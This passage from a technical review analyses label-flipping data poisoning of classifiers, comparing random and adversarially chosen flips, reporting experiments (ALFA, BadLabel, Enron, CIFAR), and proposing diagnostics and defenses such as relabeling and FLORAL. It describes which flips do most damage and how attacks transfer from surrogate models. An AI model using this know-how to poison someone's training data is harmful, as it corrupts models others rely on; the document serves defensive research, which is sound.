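| Tweets, word counts / BERT | 100% / 100% | 75% / 68% |

This test is strict because the procedure stops as soon as the estimate crosses 50%, so even a slight overestimate makes a set fail. Many of the sets contained less than 2% of the training labels. On the film reviews, relabeling the highest-ranked examples also changed predicted probabilities more than relabeling the same number at random. Influence estimates therefore work well for ranking examples in these models, but confirming that a prediction changes as estimated still requires a training run.

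Part of the error probably comes from estimating the probability instead of the score. A probability changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. At 99%, a straight-line estimate implies that the score must fall by about 49 for the probability to reach 50%, but a fall of 4.6 is enough. Applying the same formula to the score would avoid this error.

The approximation also gets worse as the number of flips grows, because the formula uses the curvature and test gradient at the clean weights, and both change as the weights move. A budget of 20% is well outside the small changes the derivation assumes. Recomputing the estimates after every few flips helps, because the new test gradient gives more weight to predictions that are now close to changing. For least squares and kernel ridge regression, the predicted scores stay exact at any budget, and only the step from scores to errors is nonlinear.

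Deep networks also violate the derivation's assumption that the penalty is convex, with a single minimum that training reaches. A deep network's penalty has many minima, training often stops before reaching one, and a new random seed may change a prediction as much as a few flips do. The kernel formula applies again to extremely wide networks, though the additive rule is exact only in the limit of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues quote a bound on the difference between a network and its kernel SVM that shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer.

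Yang and colleagues also found that random noise of up to 30% hardly lowered accuracy but clearly reduced the number of further flips needed to change a prediction. A possible explanation comes from kernel ridge regression, where random flips at 30% noise leave 40% of the average margin. Most predictions keep their sign, but an attacker has much less margin to overcome.

### The strongest evidence for the boundary

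*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares four kinds of noise at equal rates. Near-boundary noise gives examples the label of another class they resemble. To find these examples, the paper trains a network on the clean data, then uses a second network trained partly on the first one's class probabilities, which brings out similarities between classes. Locally concentrated noise flips labels in whole clusters of similar examples. Class-dependent noise flips labels mainly between classes that a network tends to confuse. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST.

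| Flipped | Uniform | Class-dependent | Locally concentrated | Near-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |

Near-boundary flips did the most damage at every rate in the table. At 35%, they lowered accuracy by 13 points more than uniform flips did. At that rate, training on the full set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% with uniform flips, but accuracy with near-boundary flips barely changed, going from 77% to 76%. On CIFAR-100, however, locally concentrated flips did the most damage.

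In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, with a probability that depended on the image, and recorded when a network learned each wrong label. They divided the 20,000 mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest learned, and trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labeled images plus one group. The group that the first network had learned earliest did the most damage.

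The harmful images resembled their wrong class. One example was an airplane in front of a large expanse of sea, labeled "ship". In a separate analysis at 20% noise, Yuan and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure each mislabeled image's distance from the centers of its wrong class and its true class, then divided the first distance by the second. The median ratio was 0.83 for the early-learned images and 3.92 for the others. Their influence estimates also indicated that the early-learned labels were more harmful, which agrees with the retraining results.

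These distances came from a network trained on the wrong labels, and that training may have moved the images closer to their wrong classes. But a network trained first on only the 30,000 correct labels also learned the same early group fastest, so the images probably resembled the wrong class from the start.

### Boundary flips that do little harm

Nearness to the class boundary can't explain these results alone, because errors there can be harmless. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) considers an annotator who draws each label at random from the true class probabilities for that example. With two classes, the error rate approaches 50% at the boundary, so the mistakes cluster there. Yet the drawn labels have the same joint distribution with the features as the true labels do, so a classifier trained on either set has the same expected error.

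In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, near-boundary noise was much more consistent than uniform noise. Similar images received the same wrong label, and the network learned the pattern. At a 35% flip rate, its predictions matched 83% of its training labels and 83% of equally corrupted validation labels, compared with 57% and 58% under uniform noise. The experiment changed both which images were flipped and which wrong class they received, since uniform flips get a random wrong class while near-boundary flips get the most similar one.

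*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. In two of its settings, every flip goes to the most likely wrong class, and the settings differ in whether examples near the decision boundary or far from it are more likely to be flipped. The distant flips did the most harm to a small neural network, significantly lowering its accuracy at rates of only 10% and 20%. The abstract says that harmful noise "targets decision boundaries", but the text explains that the worst flips create a new boundary far from the true one.

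That result comes from two-dimensional data. With five dimensions, distant flips still did the most damage at low rates, but the difference between noise that depends on the features and noise that depends only on the class seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. Other searches, including those of Biggio and colleagues for SVMs and BadLabel for deep networks, also tend to choose distant examples. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested SVMs on real data, flipping the nearest examples did less damage than flipping random ones.

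The network learned BadLabel's distant flips early. It also learned the harmful flips in the study by Yuan and colleagues early, although those lay close to the wrong class. How early a network learns a flip is therefore a better clue to the harm than the flip's distance from the boundary. In both cases, the wrong labels followed a pattern that many images shared.

### Evidence that a shared direction matters

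If flips spread a share ε of a class's labels equally across s other classes, each wrong label makes up ε/s of the total. Each wrong label becomes more common than the correct one once ε exceeds s/(s + 1), which is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five. Oyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four noise-robust training methods. They flipped labels either uniformly within each class or according to how much an image looked like other classes. The table shows the average accuracy of the four methods.

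| Flipped | How they chose the images | To one class | To two | To five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Uniformly within the class | 88.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| 20% | By similarity | 87.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| 40% | Uniformly within the class | 71.6% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 40% | By similarity | 74.3% | 77.0% | 80.7% |
| 60% | Uniformly within the class | 18.1% | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| 60% | By similarity | 31.6% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

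With 20% of labels flipped, neither the number of wrong classes nor selecting flips by similarity affects accuracy much. At 60%, sending all the uniformly selected flips to one wrong class lowers accuracy by about 50 points more than spreading them over five. Selecting flips by similarity has a smaller and less consistent effect. At 40%, it lowers accuracy by 4.7 points with two wrong classes but raises it by 2.7 with one. The one-class figures at 40% also depend heavily on a single method, whose accuracy fell to 57% under uniform selection.

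Because these flips are spread over entire classes, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones only at high flip rates, whereas flips concentrated on a group of similar images can do so at much lower rates. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a related result for inputs that recur exactly. Its lower bound on the extra error from memorizing an input's wrong labels contains the factor l²/n² for an input that appears l times among n examples. Wrong labels on common inputs therefore do more damage than the same number on rare ones. Groups of similar images may behave the same way, but the theorem does not cover them.

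Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, found a similar pattern without any training, in models that choose from a list of options after seeing labeled examples in the prompt. The same number of wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more when they were all the same rival option than when they were spread across several. Deleting the examples lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than relabeling them. The result is only an analogy, although a model that copies the labels of similar examples works somewhat like a kernel's weighted vote.

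### Diagnostics for a set of chosen flips

The easiest diagnostic is to divide the training set into ten equal bands by margin and plot the number of flips in each. Each example's margin should come from clean models that did not train on it, for instance through cross-validation, because a large network gives almost all its own training examples high margins. With 500 examples and 50 flips, random selection puts an average of five flips in each band, with a standard deviation of two.

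A peak in the plot shows where the flips are concentrated, but not that their position causes the damage. ALFA starts with the examples farthest from the boundary, and BadLabel selects confidently classified ones, so a peak at high margins may only reflect how these attacks choose which labels to flip.

Shuffling the flips within margin bands tests whether position matters. Keep the number of flips in each band but replace the flipped examples with random ones from the same band, then retrain. After at least 20 shuffles, compute

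(D_shuffled − D_random) / (D_chosen − D_random),

which is the share of the damage gap that margins alone reproduce. A value near 1 means that any examples at those margins would have done the same damage. A value near 0 means that the search found something else. Repeat the shuffle while also keeping the number of flips from each class to each other class, since a search may have favored one class.

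The ten-point example shows why both versions are needed. The worst two flips are +5 and +4, and the table gives the average damage when two flips come from different groups.

| Group from which to draw two flips | Average damage |
|---|---|
| All ten points | 9.1% |
| The four points farthest from the boundary | 10.0% |
| The five positive points | 20.5% |
| The two positive points farthest from the boundary | 30.0% |

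Matching the margins alone reproduces 4% of the gap, matching the class alone reproduces 55%, and matching both reproduces all of it. The two factors interact, so the share each seems to explain depends on which one the experimenter matches first. It is best to report all four numbers.

The reverse test is to balance the directions. With two classes, this means making half the flips in each direction, keeping the margins as similar as possible, and retraining. In the ten-point example, one flip on each side always does zero damage. If balancing removes most of the gap in a real experiment, the chosen flips worked mainly by making one class more common. If the gap remains, the flips may still be pushing the boundary in a shared direction that class counts don't reveal, such as by tilting it.

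For a linear model, the experimenter can measure how closely the flips agree in the direction they push the weights. The experimenter computes the weight change Δw for each flip on its own and removes the part parallel to the clean weights, which only rescales the scores. The measure is the length of the sum of the remaining vectors divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 1 if all the flips push the same way and 0 if they cancel. Shifts of +5 and +4 give 1, shifts of +5 and −5 give 0, and random pairs average 0.44. The experimenter should always compare the result with random sets of the same size, because the typical value falls as the number of flips grows.

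With more than two classes, the choice of images and the choice of new labels can be tested separately in four training conditions:

- the chosen images with their chosen labels
- the chosen images with random wrong labels
- random images from the same classes, with the chosen pattern of new labels
- random images with random wrong labels

If giving the same images random new labels sharply reduces the damage, it matters that many flips go from one class to the same other class. A sharp drop when we keep the pattern of labels but flip different images means that the attack depends on which members of a class it flips. To find out whether those images form groups, we can count how often a flipped image's nearest neighbors, in the features of a network trained on clean labels, have the same wrong label.

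Influence estimates need to be checked against retraining before they are used to explain the extra damage. One way to do this is to draw random and high-influence sets of 1, 5, 20 and 100 flips, and plot the predicted change in test loss against the change measured after retraining, using the same random seeds for the clean and flipped runs. For a deep network, retraining with several seeds makes it possible to compare the prediction errors with the variation between seeds. The estimates can rank groups of flips only up to the set size at which the points move away from the diagonal, where predicted and measured changes are equal.

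## Predicting when the gap will be small

The damage gap can be small for two reasons. Chosen flips may do little damage, in which case the classifier withstands any pattern of label errors at that budget. Or random and chosen flips may both do heavy damage, in which case a test with random errors gives a good estimate of the damage from an attack. A weak search for damaging flips also makes the measured gap small, so experimenters should confirm a small gap with a second search or a certificate before relying on it.

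### Well-separated classes

Chosen flips move the decision boundary, but this changes no predictions if the boundary only moves through a region with no data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into two ratios for a linear classifier with weights w. The numerator of both is the distance between the two classes' average values of w·x. The first ratio divides this distance by the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, and the second divides it by the range of w·x that a poisoned example can reach. Damage should be small when both ratios are high.

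Suya and colleagues added 3% poisoned examples to seven data sets and kept the strongest of several attacks on a linear SVM. Enron is a collection of spam and legitimate emails, and the filtered version leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary. Adult contains census records.

| Data | Clean error | Damage | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
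| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

In these attacks, the attacker chooses the features of the added examples as well as their labels. Such an attacker could also add mislabeled copies of real examples, so the best attack of this kind does at least as much damage as the best set of copies. The low damage in the top rows therefore suggests that a few label flips would also do little there, unless every attack tested was much weaker than the best possible one. The high damage on Enron doesn't show that label flips would do much there, because a poisoned email could combine extreme counts of many words, which made the reachable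 range about 100 times the separation.

Widening the range alone raises the damage. When Suya and colleagues let poisoned images of 1s and 7s have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, the damage rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points with the clean data unchanged. Flipping labels can't move examples outside the range of the real ones, so for label flips the second ratio should use the range computed from the training set.

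The evidence for separation itself is less clear. Replacing distant examples with copies of those near the boundary lowered the first ratio from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the damage from 2.4 to 8.1 points. It also lowered the second ratio, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either ratio.

A short calculation gives a limit for label flips on an SVM. Let L be the clean SVM's average hinge penalty plus its regularization term, ε the budget as a fraction, and M the average margin of the k examples with the largest margins. Flipping an example with margin m raises its penalty under the clean SVM by at most 1 + m. On the flipped labels, the clean SVM therefore scores at most L + ε(1 + M), and the retrained SVM, which minimizes this quantity, scores no higher. Each unflipped example that it gets wrong costs at least 1, and only k examples have flipped labels. The retrained SVM therefore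 disagrees with at most a share

L + ε(2 + M)

of the original training labels. With L = 0.05 and M = 2, the limit is 9% at a budget of 1%, 17% at 3% and 45% at 10%.

This check takes one training run, but the limit it gives is loose and applies to errors on the training examples, not on new ones. Suya and colleagues computed a related approximate limit for added points on the 1s and 7s. Their limit was an error of 20.1%, while the best attack reached 3.6%.

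### A label-only attack on Enron

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested how much damage an attacker can do on the Enron dataset by changing only labels. They adapted ALFA to pick emails from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the 4,137 training emails. Adding 3%, or about 124 emails, raised the error of a linear SVM by about 2 percentage points, while their attacks that also changed the features raised it by 15 to 20 points. They concluded that changing only the labels "does not give the attacker much power" by comparison.

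Other studies found that label flips can ruin a linear classifier or an SVM. The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Koh and colleagues | *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Training examples | 4,137 | 100 | 500 |
| Type of change | Added mislabeled emails | Flips in place | Flips in place |
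| Search | ALFA | Greedy with retraining | Four searches |
| Outlier filter | Removes 5% of each class | None | None |
| Result | Error up about 2 points | Error up 2.8 to 6.0 times | Error up to almost 50% |

The budget and the type of change explain much of the disagreement. Two points of damage at a 3% budget is about 0.7 points per percent. If all votes have equal weight, an added example shifts an SVM's total about half as much as a flip in place, so the equivalent for flips in place is roughly 1.3 points per percent. On Spambase, another set of emails, the two searches that Vasu and colleagues compared did 9.9 and 12.5 points of damage at a 10% budget, or 1.0 to 1.3 points per percent. The data and learners differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Enron is unusually resistant to label flips.

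The filter probably also reduced the damage, because it discards examples far from the center of their labeled class. ALFA's first pass tends to select such examples. For instance, an email deep inside the spam class lies far from the center of the legitimate emails when it is relabeled as legitimate. The training set was also much larger than in the other two studies, and Lu and colleagues saw attacks that alter features weaken as the training set grew. Choosing emails from the test set, however, should have helped the attacker.

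Koh and colleagues did not test random flips. If random flips did no damage on Enron, the measured gap would be about 2 points, but the matched-damage ratio could still be large. Repeating the experiment with 10% and 20% of labels flipped in place, with and without the filter, would better test whether label attacks are weak.

### Strong regularization

Regularization keeps the weights small, which limits how far any one example can move the boundary. In the strongly regularized SVM that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use, a flip reverses only that example's contribution, so the attacker can't do extra damage by changing the other weights.

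However, stronger regularization can raise or lower the limit L + ε(2 + M), depending on the data and the budget. It lowers M by shrinking the margins, but it raises L because the SVM fits the clean labels less well.

Experiments disagree on whether regularization reduces the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that it did when the defender tuned it on trustworthy data. Koh and colleagues prepared their attacks for one regularization strength, then varied the defender's strength from a tenth to ten times that value. With the distance filter in place, the error generally rose with stronger regularization. They suggest that a heavily regularized model can't fit the clean and the poisoned examples at once, so it fits the clean ones worse. Both teams used attacks that alter features, so neither result shows whether regularization helps against label flips. The kernel correction by Biggio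 and colleagues, which acts much like extra regularization, did little to reduce the damage from adversarially chosen flips.

Regularization has the weakest support of the conditions that might make chosen flips harmless. One could test this by training at several regularization strengths, rerunning the search for damaging flips at each one, and comparing the gap between random and chosen flips with the clean accuracy lost. If flips chosen for one strength were reused at the others, a smaller gap could come partly from the attacker assuming the wrong strength.

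### Attackers with a surrogate model or limited access

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can choose flips on a surrogate model. These flips do more damage than random ones only if flips that harm the surrogate also tend to harm the victim's model. Suppose the harm scores on the two models are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. The top 10% of flips on the surrogate average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean there, but only 1.75ρ above it on the victim's model. The attacker therefore keeps half of the advantage over random flips at a correlation of 0.5, and none at zero. This calculation ignores how flips combine.

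In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, flips computed for other linear models kept most of their effect on a linear SVM, while flips computed for an RBF kernel lost most of it. BadLabel's flips worked almost equally well on two convolutional networks. The broad type of model therefore seems to matter more than its details.

Koh and colleagues found something similar for attacks that alter features. They designed the attacks against a fully trained SVM with hinge loss, then tested them on models trained with logistic loss or with a single pass through the training data. The attacks stayed effective unless the defender discarded the examples with the highest losses.

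A defender can measure transfer directly by choosing label flips against two or three plausible surrogate models, one of them linear, and retraining the real model on each set of flipped labels. The surrogates should also be trained on a different sample of the data, because a real attacker may not have the victim's training set. If they are trained on the victim's data, the test measures only the effect of guessing the wrong model.

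Limited access works in a similar way. Suppose the budget is 5% of all labels, the attacker can reach only a random share of the examples, and the harm scores are again normally distributed.

| Share of examples within reach | Average harm of the chosen flips, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.40 |
| 100% | 2.06 |

Most of the advantage returns once the attacker can reach a few times more examples than the budget allows them to flip. This fits El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's finding that wider access does more damage than flipping a larger share of a few examples. The table doesn't apply to an attacker who controls one compact group, such as all the mail from a single sender. An attacker who flips the whole group isn't choosing among examples, but can still do far more damage than the same number of flips spread over the training set. Comparing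 a random baseline drawn from the reachable examples with one drawn from the whole training set would reveal this.

### Learners that clean labels or train against flips

The relabeling defense in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* gives each training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbors if the share of neighbors with that label reaches a threshold. A flipped example far from the decision boundary usually has correctly labeled neighbors, so the defense restores its original label. The experiments used a trusted validation set to choose k. The defense slightly lowered accuracy when there was no attack, and its benefit shrank as the threshold rose.

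Relabeling strengthens whichever label has the local majority. Take 11 neighbors, a threshold of one half, and a region where every example truly belongs to one class. If 20% of the labels there are wrong, scattered at random, about 1% are wrong after relabeling. If 40% are wrong, 25% remain wrong. If an attacker has flipped 60%, the defense raises the share of wrong labels to 75%. Uniform random flips at a 20% budget hardly ever produce a region with that many wrong labels in a large data set, but an attacker can produce one deliberately.

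Bal and colleagues compared relabeling with their defense, FLORAL, which trains a kernel SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a random selection of the examples with the largest weights, then takes one training step with the flipped labels. The table gives accuracy at the end of training under adversarially chosen flips.

| Data | Flipped | Ordinary SVM | SVM after relabeling | FLORAL |
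|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 15% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Film reviews | None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews | 30% | 87.9% | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

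On Moon, FLORAL reduced the damage at a 15% budget from 14.5 to 4.9 points, but at 25% it still lost 19.8 points. On the film reviews, RoBERTa, the language model that supplied the SVM's features, fell to 77.2% at a 40% budget when it classified the reviews itself. FLORAL did better, but most of its lead comes from using an SVM on top of those features. Training against flips added only about half a point over an ordinary SVM.

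Relabeling lowered performance by 8.7 points on clean Moon data and harmed it severely on the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped. With 15% and 20% flipped on Moon, its results match the ordinary SVM's to the last digit, so it may not have changed any labels there. Bal and colleagues adjusted its threshold to the share of flipped labels, whereas the original experiments used a fixed threshold.

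These comparisons show that FLORAL can reduce the damage from chosen flips, but they include no random flips, so they don't show that it narrows the gap. Noise-robust methods for neural networks widened the gap because most of the damage they removed came from random flips. The chosen flips in the main experiments also came from attacks on other models, a linear classifier for Moon and RoBERTa for the reviews. An attacker who searched for the flips that most harm FLORAL itself might do more damage.

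Checking a defense takes four training conditions beyond the clean run: random flips and chosen flips, each with and without the defense. The search for chosen flips should then run once more with the defense included in its training step.

### Budgets near the noise threshold

The gap is small at high flip budgets because random flips alone leave little accuracy. It equals the accuracy after random flips minus the accuracy after chosen flips, so it cannot exceed the accuracy after random flips.

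For networks trained to the end on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between BadLabel and random flips shrank from 9.1 points at a budget of 40% to 3.8 at 80%. This is because random flips at 80% already brought accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing.

With two classes, the gap need not close at the 50% threshold, where random flips leave the classifier at chance but chosen flips can push it far below. If the learner treats both classes alike, results at higher budgets follow from those at lower ones, because reversing every training label reverses every prediction. For example, flipping six of ten labels is the same as flipping the other four and then reversing all ten, so the accuracy after flipping the six and the accuracy after flipping the other four add up to 100%. In the ten-point example, the gap is therefore 70.1 percentage points at a budget of 40%, 29.9 at 60%, 9.1 at 80% and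 3.0 at 90%. It reaches zero only when every label is flipped, because random and chosen flips are then identical.

The matched-damage ratio shrinks sooner. For two balanced classes, it can't exceed 1.25 at a 40% budget, as long as the adversarially chosen flips leave the classifier at or above chance. A ratio near 1 at such a budget is not evidence about the ratio at smaller budgets. One can check whether saturation explains a small gap by plotting accuracy under random flips against the budget and marking where it approaches chance.

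### Many features and few examples

A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. Random flips then do substantial damage, because too few examples share each feature for the errors to cancel.

A simple model shows how the numbers of features d and examples n enter. Suppose the two classes are round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, centered at μ and −μ. The classifier's weights are the average of yx over the training set. At a random flip rate of η, its accuracy is approximately

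Φ((1 − 2η)‖μ‖² / √((1 − 2η)²‖μ‖² + d/n)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Flips shrink the signal by 1 − 2η but leave the sampling noise d/n as it was.

When ‖μ‖ = 2, flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves accuracy at 97.7% with 10 features and 1,000 examples, but lowers it from 86% to 76% with 1,000 features and 100 examples.

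The noise also increases the damage from chosen flips. In the small problem with many features, flipping the 20% of examples that lie farthest out along μ lowers the accuracy to about 65%, a gap of 11 points. In the large problem with few features, the best attack on this classifier does less than 2 points of damage. But the matched-damage ratio falls from about 2.3 with few features to 1.7 with many. A shortage of examples can therefore make random and chosen flips look more similar by the ratio while widening the gap in points.

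In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's SVM experiments, the ratio was also lower with 100 training examples than with 300 for both kernels. Readers can test their own data by training on a quarter, half and all of the examples, flipping the same percentage of labels each time. If the damage from random flips falls steadily as examples are added, sampling noise is the likely cause. If it levels off well above zero, the cause may be the learner's penalty, as in Long and Servedio's data set, where more data does not help.

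### Low clean accuracy

A two-class model with 60% accuracy on balanced data is only 10 points above chance. Random flips can remove most of that margin, so chosen flips can do much more damage only if they push the model well below chance. Vasu and colleagues compared searches for chosen flips but did not test random ones. At a 20% budget, the searches did 4.4 and 11.9 points of damage on Ember, where the clean error was 41.1%, compared with 17.1 and 25.1 points on Spambase.

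Low accuracy alone does not reliably predict a small gap. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested a linear SVM on a parabolic pattern and found a gap of 19.2 points even though the clean error was 23.5%. High accuracy does not prevent severe damage either. Suya and colleagues attacked seven data sets, and the filtered Enron emails had the lowest clean error, 0.2%, but the highest damage, although those attacks also changed features.

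The examples that the classifier gets right are more informative, since only they can add to the damage. On Adult, Suya and colleagues found a ratio of separation to spread of 1.45 over all test examples, but 9.65 over the correctly classified ones. The classifier made many mistakes, but the examples it got right were well separated, and the attacks added only 3.2 points of error. A histogram of the margins of correctly classified test examples gives the same information for any linear model. If few margins lie just above zero, small shifts of the boundary will do little further damage, however low the clean accuracy is.
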